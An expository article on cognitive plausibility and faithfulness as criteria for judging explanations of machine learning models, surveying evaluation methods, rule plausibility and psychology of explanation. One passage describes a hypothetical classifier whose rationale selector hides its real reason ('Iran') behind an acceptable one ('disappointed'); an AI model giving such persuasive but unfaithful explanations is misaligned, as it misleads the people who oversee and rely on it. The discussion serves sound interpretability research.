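# Cognitive plausibility as a criterion for evaluating explanations of machine learning models

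## Explanations of model outputs and the two ways to judge them

Cognitive plausibility is a criterion for evaluating explanations of machine learning models. An explanation is cognitively plausible when it makes sense to a person as a reason for the model's output because it fits the concepts, knowledge and reasoning the person already uses. Cognitive plausibility is one kind of plausibility, the broader property of seeming reasonable or convincing to a person, whether or not the explanation is true of the model. Researchers contrast plausibility with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what led the model to its output.

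A machine learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using numerical parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. The input might be a loan application, an X-ray or a sentence, and the output a decision, a diagnosis or a label. Each piece of the input is an input feature, such as the applicant's income, one pixel of the image or one word of the sentence. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so for text the features are usually tokens. Nobody writes down the model's rules. A large model can have billions of parameters, and someone who inspected them all would still not know why the model rejected a particular loan application.

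Some systems do not need to explain their outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Either mistakes do little harm, or long testing and use have given people enough reason to trust the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation comes from "incompleteness", which means that people want something from the system that they could not fully write into its objective or its tests. For example, a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment, and a lender may want a fair classifier but be unable to define fairness in code. An explanation gives a person the chance to notice such a gap. Uncertainty is a different problem because it can be quantified, as when an engineer estimates the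 error in a missile's position and includes it in the calculations.

People want explanations for different purposes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who looks for the cause of an error. It also discusses United States law, which requires a creditor who denies a loan to send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons", and requires those reasons to be the actual basis of the decision.

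### One output, four explanations

Suppose a developer trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". Given the sentence "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", it outputs "positive". A person might ask why, since the sentence contains both praise and a complaint. Explanations of that output can take at least four forms. The examples here are illustrations, not the products of real methods.

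A token attribution scores each of the nine words by its influence on the output: +0.6 for "superb", −0.3 for "dull", +0.1 for "acting" and about zero for the rest. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, represents such an explanation as a list of numbers, one per token, and describes several families of methods for computing them. Some of these methods delete or replace a word and measure the change in the output.

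An if-then rule states a condition that is enough for the output: if the review contains "superb", the classifier outputs "positive". *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes Anchors, a method for finding such rules. Anchors makes altered copies of the text that keep the rule's words and blank out some of the others, runs the model on the copies, and counts how often the output stays the same. It returns the shortest rule for which that share is high enough. A short rule can leave out a lot. *A Sea of Words* (2022) considers a classifier that outputs "positive" if a text contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a text with all three words, a version of Anchors that searches every candidate provably returns "good" alone. This rule is correct, but a user who saw only this rule would not learn that "not" and "bad"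 together are also enough.

A concept-based explanation names ideas that a person can recognise and scores their influence on the output. For example, "praise of the acting" pushed the output strongly towards "positive", and "criticism of the plot" pushed it weakly the other way. Neither phrase occurs in the review, so the method has to supply the names. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which also deals with film reviews, a language model is given the passages that activate a concept most strongly and told to sum up what they share in no more than ten words, or to reply that it found no relation. *ConSim* (2025) instead presents each concept as a short list of words. In one example, for a classifier of occupations, a concept containing "surgeon", "neurosurgery", "surgery" and similar words counts towards the class "surgeon".

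If the classifier is a language model, it can also explain its own answer in ordinary language, with a sentence such as "The reviewer finds the plot dull, but the praise for the acting outweighs the complaint." Sun notes that this self-explanation can come before the answer, after it or together with it. When it comes after, the answer is already fixed, and the explanation is not guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at it.

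### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most readers would accept any of these four explanations, but whether any of them is true of the classifier is a separate question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often conflated the two. Using terms from earlier work, they distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Other authors call plausibility "persuasiveness" and faithfulness "fidelity".

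Either property can occur without the other. Two versions of the film classifier could both output "positive" for this sentence, but for different reasons. The first responds to words of praise and blame, and "superb" outweighs "dull". The second was trained on data in which reviews that mentioned a plot happened to be favourable, so it outputs "positive" whenever the word "plot" occurs.

| What drives the classifier | Word that the explanation gives as the reason | Plausible? | Faithful? |
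|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and blame | "superb" | Yes | Yes |
| The word "plot" | "superb" | Yes | No |
| The word "plot" | "plot" | No | Yes |
| The word "plot" | "is" | No | No |

The first two rows contain the same explanation of the same output, so a reader who has only the sentence, the label and the explanation cannot tell which classifier produced the label. A better explanation method would not make the second classifier's reason sound right, because the actual reason is a bad one.

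An implausible explanation may therefore be very useful to a developer, or it may be worthless. In the occupation example in *ConSim*, two concepts count towards "dentist". One consists of words such as "dentistry", "dental" and "tooth", and the other of "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". The method that extracted the concepts may have gone wrong, or the classifier may really treat signs of an Indian background as evidence that someone is a dentist. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes the general point that people who meet an unexpected explanation cannot confidently say whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the model.

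Jacovi and Goldberg worried more about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. One way to produce them is to train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and have it comment on a model's outputs. The comments will read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model produced those outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If it does not, they write, this may be the worst case of all, because the judge acts on the explanation and the decision has legal consequences.

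*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a pair of models in which one turns a third model's internal state into text and the other reconstructs the state from that text. The pair could develop a private code, in which a string such as "bagh kel kel 35" lets the second model recover the state perfectly. The string would contain all the information, but no person could read it, let alone find it convincing.

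Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that human ratings of an explanation should not be used to test its faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it, so the ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model.

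Tests of faithfulness check the explanation against the model instead. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes two common ones. Suppose the film classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, and the explanation picks out "superb". Deleting that word lowers the probability to 0.30. This drop of 0.60 is the explanation's comprehensiveness score, and a larger drop is better. Keeping only "superb" gives a probability of 0.88. The difference of 0.02 from the original probability is the sufficiency score, for which a smaller number is better.

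The two tests can disagree. Suppose the reviewer had called the acting "superb and moving", and either adjective alone were enough for a positive output. "Superb" would then score very well on sufficiency but very badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves "moving" in place. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures, and a third that compares attribution scores with changes in the output, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation loses information by simplifying, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which it misdescribes the model. They prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or range of inputs.

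### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and what the participants do, and later surveys still use their scheme. One of its categories is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students do homework with its hints and then take a test. The explanations are judged by the diagnoses or the test scores. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend how much explanations from other people would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose.

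Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations, such as the token scores and the concepts for the film review, and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what changes to the review would turn "positive" into "negative".

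Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. A program computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of words in a rule, on the assumption that shorter rules are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this approach is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy is reliable.

Plausibility belongs mainly to human-grounded evaluation. Forced choice tests it most directly, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe that design as a quantitative check of face validity, or whether an explanation looks right. Plausibility also enters functionally grounded evaluation when researchers collect human rationales, the parts of an input that people mark as the reason for a label, and compute how much an explanation overlaps with them. In application-grounded studies, plausibility matters only through its effects. For example, a doctor may act on an explanation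 because it is convincing, but researchers score the diagnosis.

Simulation is harder to classify. Jacovi and Goldberg mention forward simulation among the tests of faithfulness, because it checks whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. Sun counts the ability to predict a model's behaviour under a third criterion, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach a goal. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large general-purpose models, put a version of it under plausibility. The disagreement is partly about labels, but it also affects how results are read. When a method scores well on "plausibility", readers still have to find out whether participants said they liked its explanations or used them to predict something, since only predictions can be checked against the model's behaviour.

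Researchers disagree about whether plausibility should count in an explanation's favour, but it is now standard to evaluate explanations for both faithfulness and plausibility. Yang and colleagues say that evaluation usually takes these two perspectives, and they define a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that each proposed an automatic measure of explanation quality, and merged the measures into 41 groups. Of these, 18 directly target faithfulness and 12 target plausibility.

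The group with the most publications (119) compares explanations with a known right answer, and the review counts it towards both criteria. This is sound when researchers have built the data or the model so that they know what drives the output. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that when the "right answer" is a human rationale, the score tends to reflect plausibility, because there is no reason to assume that the model's grounds match a person's. A perfectly accurate explanation of the classifier that responds to "plot" would fail when compared with a human rationale.

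## What makes an explanation cognitively plausible

Researchers measure plausibility in several ways. Some measure how much an explanation overlaps with a human rationale, and some ask people whether they accept the explanation. Others worry that an explanation might persuade people to accept a wrong output. Cognitive scientists use "cognitive plausibility" to describe a property of the model itself. An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

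### Four senses of the term

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) roughly equates plausibility with the likelihood that a user accepts a model as an explanation for a prediction. Acceptance depends on the user's perception, so researchers measure it with ratings and forced choices. In the paper's crowdsourced experiments, participants saw pairs of if-then rules with dictionary definitions of "plausible", such as "seeming reasonable or probable", and marked their preference on a five-point scale. The instructions told them that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct.

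In these experiments the rule is the model, so it cannot misrepresent the model. A participant who reads that a mushroom with a white veil and a silky stalk is poisonous judges a claim about mushrooms. With the film classifier, the explanation "superb" is a claim about the classifier, so "acceptance" can mean believing that the classifier responds to the word or agreeing that the word makes sense as a reason. A developer who has seen many bad classifiers might readily believe that this one responds to the word "plot", and still reject "plot" as a reason for calling a review positive. Cognitive plausibility concerns the second kind of acceptance, so the developer's belief does not make the explanation plausible.

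Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, distinguish a broad and a narrow sense of plausibility in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). In the broad sense, plausibility is how reasonable people judge an explanation to be, given what they know. In the narrow sense, it is agreement with the reasons a person would give, measured by the explanation's similarity to human rationales. Using human rationales is cheaper than recruiting judges for every new method, but it leaves out any reasoning that people cannot mark in the text. For example, a reader of a review who thinks the praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot can highlight "superb" and "dull", but cannot highlight the judgment that one outweighs the other.

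People tend to accept a model's output more when its explanation matches their own reasons. Jin and colleagues reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons, each of whom graded brain tumours in 25 MRI scans. The surgeons gave their own grade, saw the model's grade with a heatmap of the image regions behind it, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. Agreement is only a rough measure of acceptance, because a surgeon who ignored the model could still have reached the same grade. Surgeons who already agreed with the model may also have rated its heatmap more generously.

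A third sense is persuasiveness, which Jacovi and Goldberg contrast with faithfulness. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they note that persuasiveness does not depend on whether the model's prediction is correct. They imagine a model with a selector, which picks some words of a review, and a predictor, which sees only those words and outputs a label. The review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has already chosen the label "negative" because of the word "Iran", and the label would change if the word were "Hawaii". But the selector was also rewarded during training for imitating human rationales, and people avoid giving a reason like "Iran", so it passes on "disappointed" instead and the predictor outputs "negative". A reader who saw "disappointed" as the explanation would think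 the model had made an innocent mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, assign blame or justify themselves, among other purposes, but someone who asks about a model's decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded to accept it. Neither ratings nor overlap with human rationales directly measures persuasion. A better test would be to show people the same outputs with and without explanations and count how many correct and incorrect outputs they believe in each case.

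*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which is about language models' self-explanations, calls an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", a definition very close to cognitive plausibility. The paper also links plausibility to a language model's ability to simulate human-like thought. But an explanation can sound like human reasoning even if the model that wrote it works nothing like a person.

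Whether the model does work like a person is what cognitive scientists ask. Reviewing Beinborn and Hollenstein's book *Cognitive Plausibility in Natural Language Processing*, Matusevych (2024) describes cognitive plausibility as how "human-like" a model is, and lists the three dimensions that the book covers:

- Behaviour is the similarity between the model's decisions and people's. Evidence includes the model's answers on sets of test sentences and its performance on easy and difficult examples.
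- Representation is the similarity between the structures in which the model and people hold information. Researchers can check whether words that are close together inside the model are also words that people judge similar, or whether the model's internal state predicts brain activity.
- Procedure is the similarity between the strategies they use. For example, researchers can compare the words that a model weights most heavily with where readers look.

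Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, set a stricter condition. The way a model learns, processes and represents information must plausibly correspond to what humans can do, so similar answers are not enough. They place this condition at the "algorithmic level", vision scientist David Marr's term for the steps and representations a system uses, as distinct from the problem it solves and its physical machinery. They find many popular language models cognitively implausible in several ways. The dispute continues in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators. One of them, Resnik, doubts that language models are useful as cognitive models at any of Marr's levels, and the reply points to parallels between artificial neural networks and the human visual system.

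A test of tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, shows how far this sense is from the others. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) uses the British Lexicon Project, which recorded how quickly and how accurately people recognised 28,730 English words. The paper gives each word a "chunkability" score:

chunkability = 1 − (number of tokens ÷ number of characters)

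The seven-letter word "teacher" has a chunkability of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 as a single token and 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 if the tokenizer splits it into "teach" and "er". A cognitively plausible tokenizer should keep easily recognised words whole, so chunkability should rise with people's accuracy and fall with their reaction time. Participants in this test do not see or judge explanations.

According to Matusevych, the book argues that people find the behaviour of a human-like model more intuitive to interpret. If a model made decisions as people do, a faithful explanation of its output should usually sound reasonable to them. But people also have biases that they would not offer as reasons. If a human-like model shared such a bias, many readers would still find a faithful explanation of its output unacceptable.

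In *Towards Cognitively More Plausible Models*, the last chapter of their book, Beinborn and Hollenstein (2024) report that they could not identify a single approach that improves all three dimensions at once. They recommend treating cognitive plausibility as a matter of degree and comparing models on clearly defined aspects of it. Fürnkranz and colleagues had taken a similar approach to explanations by making all of their definitions comparative.

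### Comprehensible, justifiable, plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues divide interpretability into three levels and define one property at each.

| Level | Property | Model A has more of the property than model B if |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Comprehensibility | a user makes fewer mistakes when applying A to random new cases from the task's domain than when applying B |
| Epistemic | Justifiability | A violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes |
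| Pragmatic | Plausibility | a user is more likely to accept A |

Understanding a model at the syntactic level means grasping what it contains, much as a student grasps a definition in a textbook. Researchers can test this by having people apply the model. Suppose people use each of two rules to label 100 new film reviews. If they depart from the first rule 3 times and from the second 12 times, the first is more comprehensible. This test measures only how well people follow a rule, which may itself label the reviews badly.

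The epistemic level concerns how well an explanation fits existing domain knowledge. Fürnkranz and colleagues take the idea of justifiability from Martens and Baesens, who treat domain knowledge as a set of constraints. Some are hard, meaning the model must satisfy them, and others are soft. Monotonicity is a typical constraint. For example, a lender may know that, all else equal, a higher income should never lower an applicant's chance of a loan. Simply counting violations is a crude measure because it gives trivial and glaring violations equal weight.

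At the pragmatic level, plausibility depends on whether the model serves the user's purpose. The prediction that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to understand and agrees with experience, but it will not satisfy someone who wants a weather forecast explained. The right explanation also depends on who is asking. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a doctor might attribute an infection to the patient's medical conditions, while the patient might attribute it to their own habits.

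The paper counts plausibility as an aspect of epistemic interpretability in one passage and as an aspect of pragmatic interpretability in the next. The inconsistency is understandable, because people accept an explanation largely because it fits their prior knowledge. The pragmatic level also combines acceptance with usefulness, although people may accept an explanation that does nothing for their purpose.

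### Whether each level presupposes the one before

Fürnkranz and colleagues hold that comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility build on one another. A person has to comprehend a model before checking it against what they know, and a model that conflicts with domain knowledge is not plausible. Taken literally, the definitions do not imply this, because they only rank models. One model could be more plausible than another while being harder to apply and worse at respecting constraints. The claim must therefore be that an explanation has to be comprehensible enough to be justifiable, and justifiable enough to be plausible.

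It is doubtful that a model must be comprehensible to be justifiable. Nobody can apply a neural network with a billion parameters by hand. But suppose one of a lender's constraints is that raising an applicant's income must never lower the approval score. A program can feed the network thousands of loan applications, raise the income in each and check whether the score ever falls. If it never does, the network satisfies the constraint even though the lender doesn't comprehend it. Users need to comprehend the model only if they have to do the checking themselves.

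Users can also accept a rule that they have misunderstood, although they must take it to mean something. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) concedes that a decision maker who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it, and that in many cases the reverse is true. Kliegr and Fürnkranz are also two of the three people who say that the levels build on one another.

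The step from justifiability to the pragmatic level fails if "pragmatic" means that the explanation serves a purpose. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves consistently, judges explanations by simulatability. Its example is a model that explains that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This policy is silly because it would turn away a history student and let through a dangerous request that used another word. An accurate explanation of it would still help a safety auditor a great deal, because the auditor would learn from it where the model will refuse too much and where too little.

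Fürnkranz and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if "pragmatic" means acceptance as a reason, because most people will reject a reason that contradicts what they know. But this is a strong tendency, not a precondition, since people sometimes give up a belief when an explanation and the evidence for it are good enough.

### Some hard cases

Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days. Its syntactic interpretability is high because anyone with a calendar can apply it correctly. Its epistemic interpretability is low because it conflicts with the knowledge that the number of the day has no bearing on the temperature. A constraint like the lender's, which fixes the direction of an effect, does not capture this conflict, so the user's constraints must also include some about which features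 are relevant.

Fürnkranz and colleagues consider a model that always predicts the majority class hardly justifiable. Suppose that 90 of every 100 borrowers repay, and a lender's model approves everyone. The model is right 90% of the time, and no user could misapply it. It also satisfies the lender's monotonicity constraint, which requires that a higher income never lower an applicant's score, because every applicant gets the same score. The model is unjustifiable only if the user's knowledge includes the claim that income, debts or something else about the applicant ought to make a difference. The explanation "we approved you because we approve everyone" is true and complete, but most applicants would not regard it as a reason.

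Some rules are consistent with prior knowledge and still sound wrong. The system Explain-a-LOD searched public databases for facts that predict the quality of living in a city. People gave high ratings to one rule that predicts high quality where many events take place and to another that predicts it in cities that have hosted the Olympic Summer Games. They gave low ratings to a rule that predicts high quality if at least one record was made in the city and the city has at least 22 companies or organisations. Fürnkranz and colleagues regard all of these rules as comprehensible and justifiable. They write that the number of records made in a city is not an obvious part of its quality of living, but that it is reasonable to expect the two to be correlated.

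If that is right, counting violated constraints cannot separate the rules, and plausibility must involve something more. People may want a condition that could itself be part of the reason. Events make a city pleasant to live in, while a record made there is at most a by-product of a rich cultural life. Raters may also favour familiar associations. Another highly rated rule predicted low quality of living for any African capital, which is not a reason but a generalisation that many raters will have met before. Plausibility is also influenced by whether a rule's conditions belong together, which researchers study as semantic coherence.

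The last hard case is an explanation that is true but surprising. Jin and colleagues discuss an image classifier that tells bees from flies and recognises a bee by features of the flower in the picture. A heatmap alone may puzzle the viewer. If a text names the highlighted features, the viewer can follow how the classifier reached its answer, even though a flower is poor evidence of a bee. This explanation is comprehensible but not justifiable or plausible. It is also useful, because it shows that the classifier would probably fail on a bee in flight.

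Jin and colleagues point out that an implausible explanation of a correct output may reveal a bias, as it does here, or new knowledge. Suppose a model grades tumours accurately from a region that surgeons have always ignored. The explanation contradicts the surgeons' prior knowledge, but that knowledge may need correcting. If later studies confirm the pattern, the same explanation will become plausible. A plausibility score therefore depends on both the explanation and what the people judging it believed at the time.

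### Perceived and warranted plausibility

Kliegr and colleagues deal with such cases by distinguishing how plausible a rule seems to people from how plausible the data make it. They call these perceived plausibility and objective, data-driven plausibility. The latter can also be called warranted plausibility, since it is what the data entitle a person to believe. It has two components, and both come from counting. For a rule of the form "if A and B, then C", let *a* be the number of cases that meet the conditions and have the outcome C, *b* the number that meet the conditions but lack the outcome, and *N* the number of all cases. Then

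confidence = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

support = *a* / *N*

Confidence estimates the probability of C given A and B, and support shows how many observations that estimate is based on. Cognitive scientists call these the strength and the weight of the evidence, respectively.

Kliegr and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rules about films. One predicts a good rating for English-language films released in 2006, with 80% confidence and 10% support. The other predicts a good rating for films released in 2006 and directed by John Smith, with 90% confidence and 1% support. In a collection of 1,000 films, the language rule would be right for 100 films and wrong for 25, while the director rule would be right for 10 and wrong for 1. If each rule covered two more films with bad ratings, the director rule's confidence would fall from about 91% to 77%, but the language rule's would fall only from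 80% to 79%.

Psychologists have found that people overvalue the strength of evidence and undervalue its weight, an error called insensitivity to sample size. Even psychologists with statistical training make it. People who see the two rules may therefore find the director rule more plausible than the data warrant. Kliegr and colleagues suggest showing counts, such as "80 out of 100 films", instead of percentages, because people make fewer errors with frequencies. Their review applies findings from general psychology, and they say follow-up studies with machine learning models are needed.

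A rule-learning algorithm that searches through hundreds of attributes will find rules that fit a few cases perfectly by chance. One rule in the experiments of Fürnkranz and colleagues predicts a low risk of traffic accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006. Hardly any country meets both conditions, so even a confidence of 100% would be very little evidence for the rule.

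Kliegr and colleagues think that aligning perceived plausibility with data-driven plausibility should be central to interpretable machine learning. This is a better goal than raising perceived plausibility alone, because it gives people a reason to distrust an attractive rule that has little support in the data. But the data can mislead too. The film classifier that responds to "plot" learned from reviews in which the word usually accompanied praise. In those reviews, the rule "if the review contains 'plot', it is positive" could have high confidence and high support. A reader who finds the rule absurd knows that people also mention the plot to complain about it, which the training data do not show, so aligning the reader's judgement with these data would make it worse.

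Warrant of this kind also differs from faithfulness, because confidence and support measure how well a rule fits the cases in a dataset, not whether a particular neural network uses that rule. A rule about English-language films could be well supported even if the network that rated the films relied on their budgets.

### A definition that includes the listener

Philosophers of science also ask what makes an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating explanations*, draw on four approaches from that field to judge causal explanations of neural networks by their explanatory virtues. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (LLM stands for large language model), focus more on the person who receives the explanation. They start from counterfactual explanations, which identify a fact without which the output would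 have been different. They argue that a definition of a good explanation must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explanation could offer.

Suppose a model rejected a loan application that it would have approved if the applicant had earned more or if the credit file had not contained a missed payment. The applicant knows their income but has never heard of the missed payment, so learning of the payment tells them much more. If they are certain that they have always paid on time, the lender will also have to show them the record before the explanation convinces them.

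The listener's beliefs that concern Mahon and colleagues are about particular facts, such as whether this applicant missed a payment, whereas the prior knowledge in Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition of justifiability is about general relations, such as whether missed payments indicate anything about a borrower. An explanation can be plausible in one respect and not the other, as when an applicant agrees that missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan but denies having missed any.

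The counterfactual requirement also excludes explanations that a definition based on acceptance would allow. For the classifier that responds to "plot", a user would probably accept "superb" as the reason for a positive output, but deleting "superb" would leave the output unchanged. "Plot" did affect the output, so it passes this part of the test even though it sounds absurd as a reason. The listener's beliefs can then help in choosing among the facts that affected the output, but they cannot make an irrelevant fact a good explanation.

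Mahon and colleagues use their definition to examine why good explanations of language model outputs are hard to produce. One difficulty is that the input can contain duplicate evidence. In the review that calls the acting "superb and moving", removing either adjective alone leaves the output positive, so neither word passes the counterfactual test by itself. When a language model answers a question from several pages of text, there may be many such duplicates. Anyone explaining the answer would have to find a combination of passages that made the difference and have some idea of which ones the reader already knew.

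## Which explanations people prefer, and why

Psychologists and philosophers studied how people explain things to one another long before anyone had to explain a classifier. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from this research and complained that most work on explainable AI ignored it and relied on the researchers' own sense of what a good explanation is.

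### What people want when they ask why

Someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened instead of some alternative, which philosophers call the foil. A good answer names a difference between the event and the foil. In Miller's example, a program identifies small creatures in pictures. If the program outputs "fly" and the user expected "beetle", mentioning the six legs doesn't help, because beetles also have six legs. A useful answer is that this creature has five eyes and a beetle has two. If the user had expected "spider", the number of legs would be a useful answer.

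People also leave out most of an event's causes when they explain it. Miller recounts an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which participants read a short story about a teenager who, under the influence of drugs, drives a truck into the car of a Mr Jones and kills him. A later diagram of the story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. Participants imagined that they were relatives of Mr Jones and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read that he took an unusual route home tended to wish he had not taken it, and those who had read that he left a little early tended to wish he had not left early. They did not simply choose the least probable event in the story. When participants imagined being the teenager's relatives instead, they more often wished that the teenager had acted differently.

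People tend to prefer abnormal causes to normal ones, even when the normal ones are more certain. Faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere both contributed to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The oxygen was definitely there, while the seals were only a likely cause, but "faulty seals" is the better explanation because the listener already knows that every shuttle launches through oxygen.

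Statistics on their own also make poor explanations. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. They want to know what caused their own mark, or at least what caused everyone's. Miller writes that "probabilities probably don't matter", meaning that citing them is less effective than citing causes, and that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person, although truth and likelihood still matter to some extent.

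People tend to prefer simpler explanations, even when a more complex one is somewhat more probable. In one experiment that Miller describes, a woman has gained weight and suffers from fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. This preference may simply reflect good probabilistic reasoning. If each of the four conditions had a one-in-ten chance, the last three would occur together only once in a thousand cases. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo therefore told participants how common each disease was, and in some versions made a combination of diseases more probable than a single disease. People still leaned towards the single disease, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was much more probable.

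### Four formal models and human judgement

If the best explanation is not the most probable one, it would be useful to know what people do maximise. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, tested four answers from computer science. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each variable given its causes. In such a network, an explanation of an observed event *o* is a hypothesis *h* that gives values to some of the other variables, such as "genetic risk present, vaccination absent". The four models score hypotheses differently:

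- Most Probable Explanation (MPE) uses p(*h* | *o*), the probability of the hypothesis given that the event has happened. The hypothesis must give a value to every unobserved variable.
- Most Relevant Explanation (MRE) takes p(*o* | *h*), the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true, and divides it by the sum of the same quantity for all rival hypotheses.
- Explanation Tree (ET) builds up a hypothesis one variable at a time, each time adding the variable that carries the most information about the remaining unknowns. It then ranks the finished hypotheses by p(*h* | *o*).
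- Causal Explanation Tree (CET) also adds one variable at a time, but chooses the one with the most causal influence on the event. Its score is log[p(*o* | someone sets *h*) ÷ p(*o*)], which measures how much more probable the event would become if someone intervened to make *h* true.

The Challenger case shows how these can favor different explanations. Suppose that one launch in 50 has faulty seals, half of those explode, and one in 500 of the others does. About 1.2% of all launches then explode. After an explosion, the probability that the seals were faulty is 84% and the probability that there was oxygen is 100%, so oxygen is more probable. But the probability of an explosion is 50% given faulty seals and only 1.2% given oxygen, so the seals score far higher on MRE's measure. CET also favors the seals, because making them faulty multiplies the chance of an explosion by about 42, while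 oxygen, which is there anyway, multiplies it by 1 and scores log 1 = 0.

Pacer and colleagues taught each participant one of two networks. In the smaller one, a disease among aliens depends on a genetic risk factor and on vaccination. In the larger one, an alien has a fever if its body contains two particular proteins. Disease A produces both proteins, disease B produces one, and diseases C and D each produce the other, so A alone causes a fever, as does B together with C or D. Some participants learned the same structures through stories about lake ecology. Everyone could consult the causal structure and the frequency of each cause throughout.

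In the first experiment, 109 people who had passed the reading checks wrote the single best explanation of the event. For the smaller network, 73% cited the genetic risk together with the missing vaccination. For the larger one, 43% wrote "B and C" and 40% wrote "A". In the second experiment, 165 people rated ready-made explanations on a slider from very bad to very good. For each model, the table gives the rank correlation between its scores and how often people wrote each explanation (1 would be perfect agreement), followed by a measure of how well its ranking overlapped with people's ratings.

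| Model | Written, smaller network | Written, larger network | Rated, smaller network (maximum 3.5) | Rated, larger network (maximum 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 0.32 | −0.06 | 2.64 | 5.26 |
| MRE | 0.83 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 5.43 |
| ET | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.55 | 4.99 |
| CET | 0.93 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 5.60 |

CET came first in every column and MRE second. The two models that rank by p(*h* | *o*) did much worse. A random order without ties would score about 2.5 and 4.8 on average, so ET did only slightly better than chance on the ratings. MPE's 5.26 overstates how well it did, because it ranked only two of the thirteen explanations in the larger network and tied the rest, and the scoring method favors ties.

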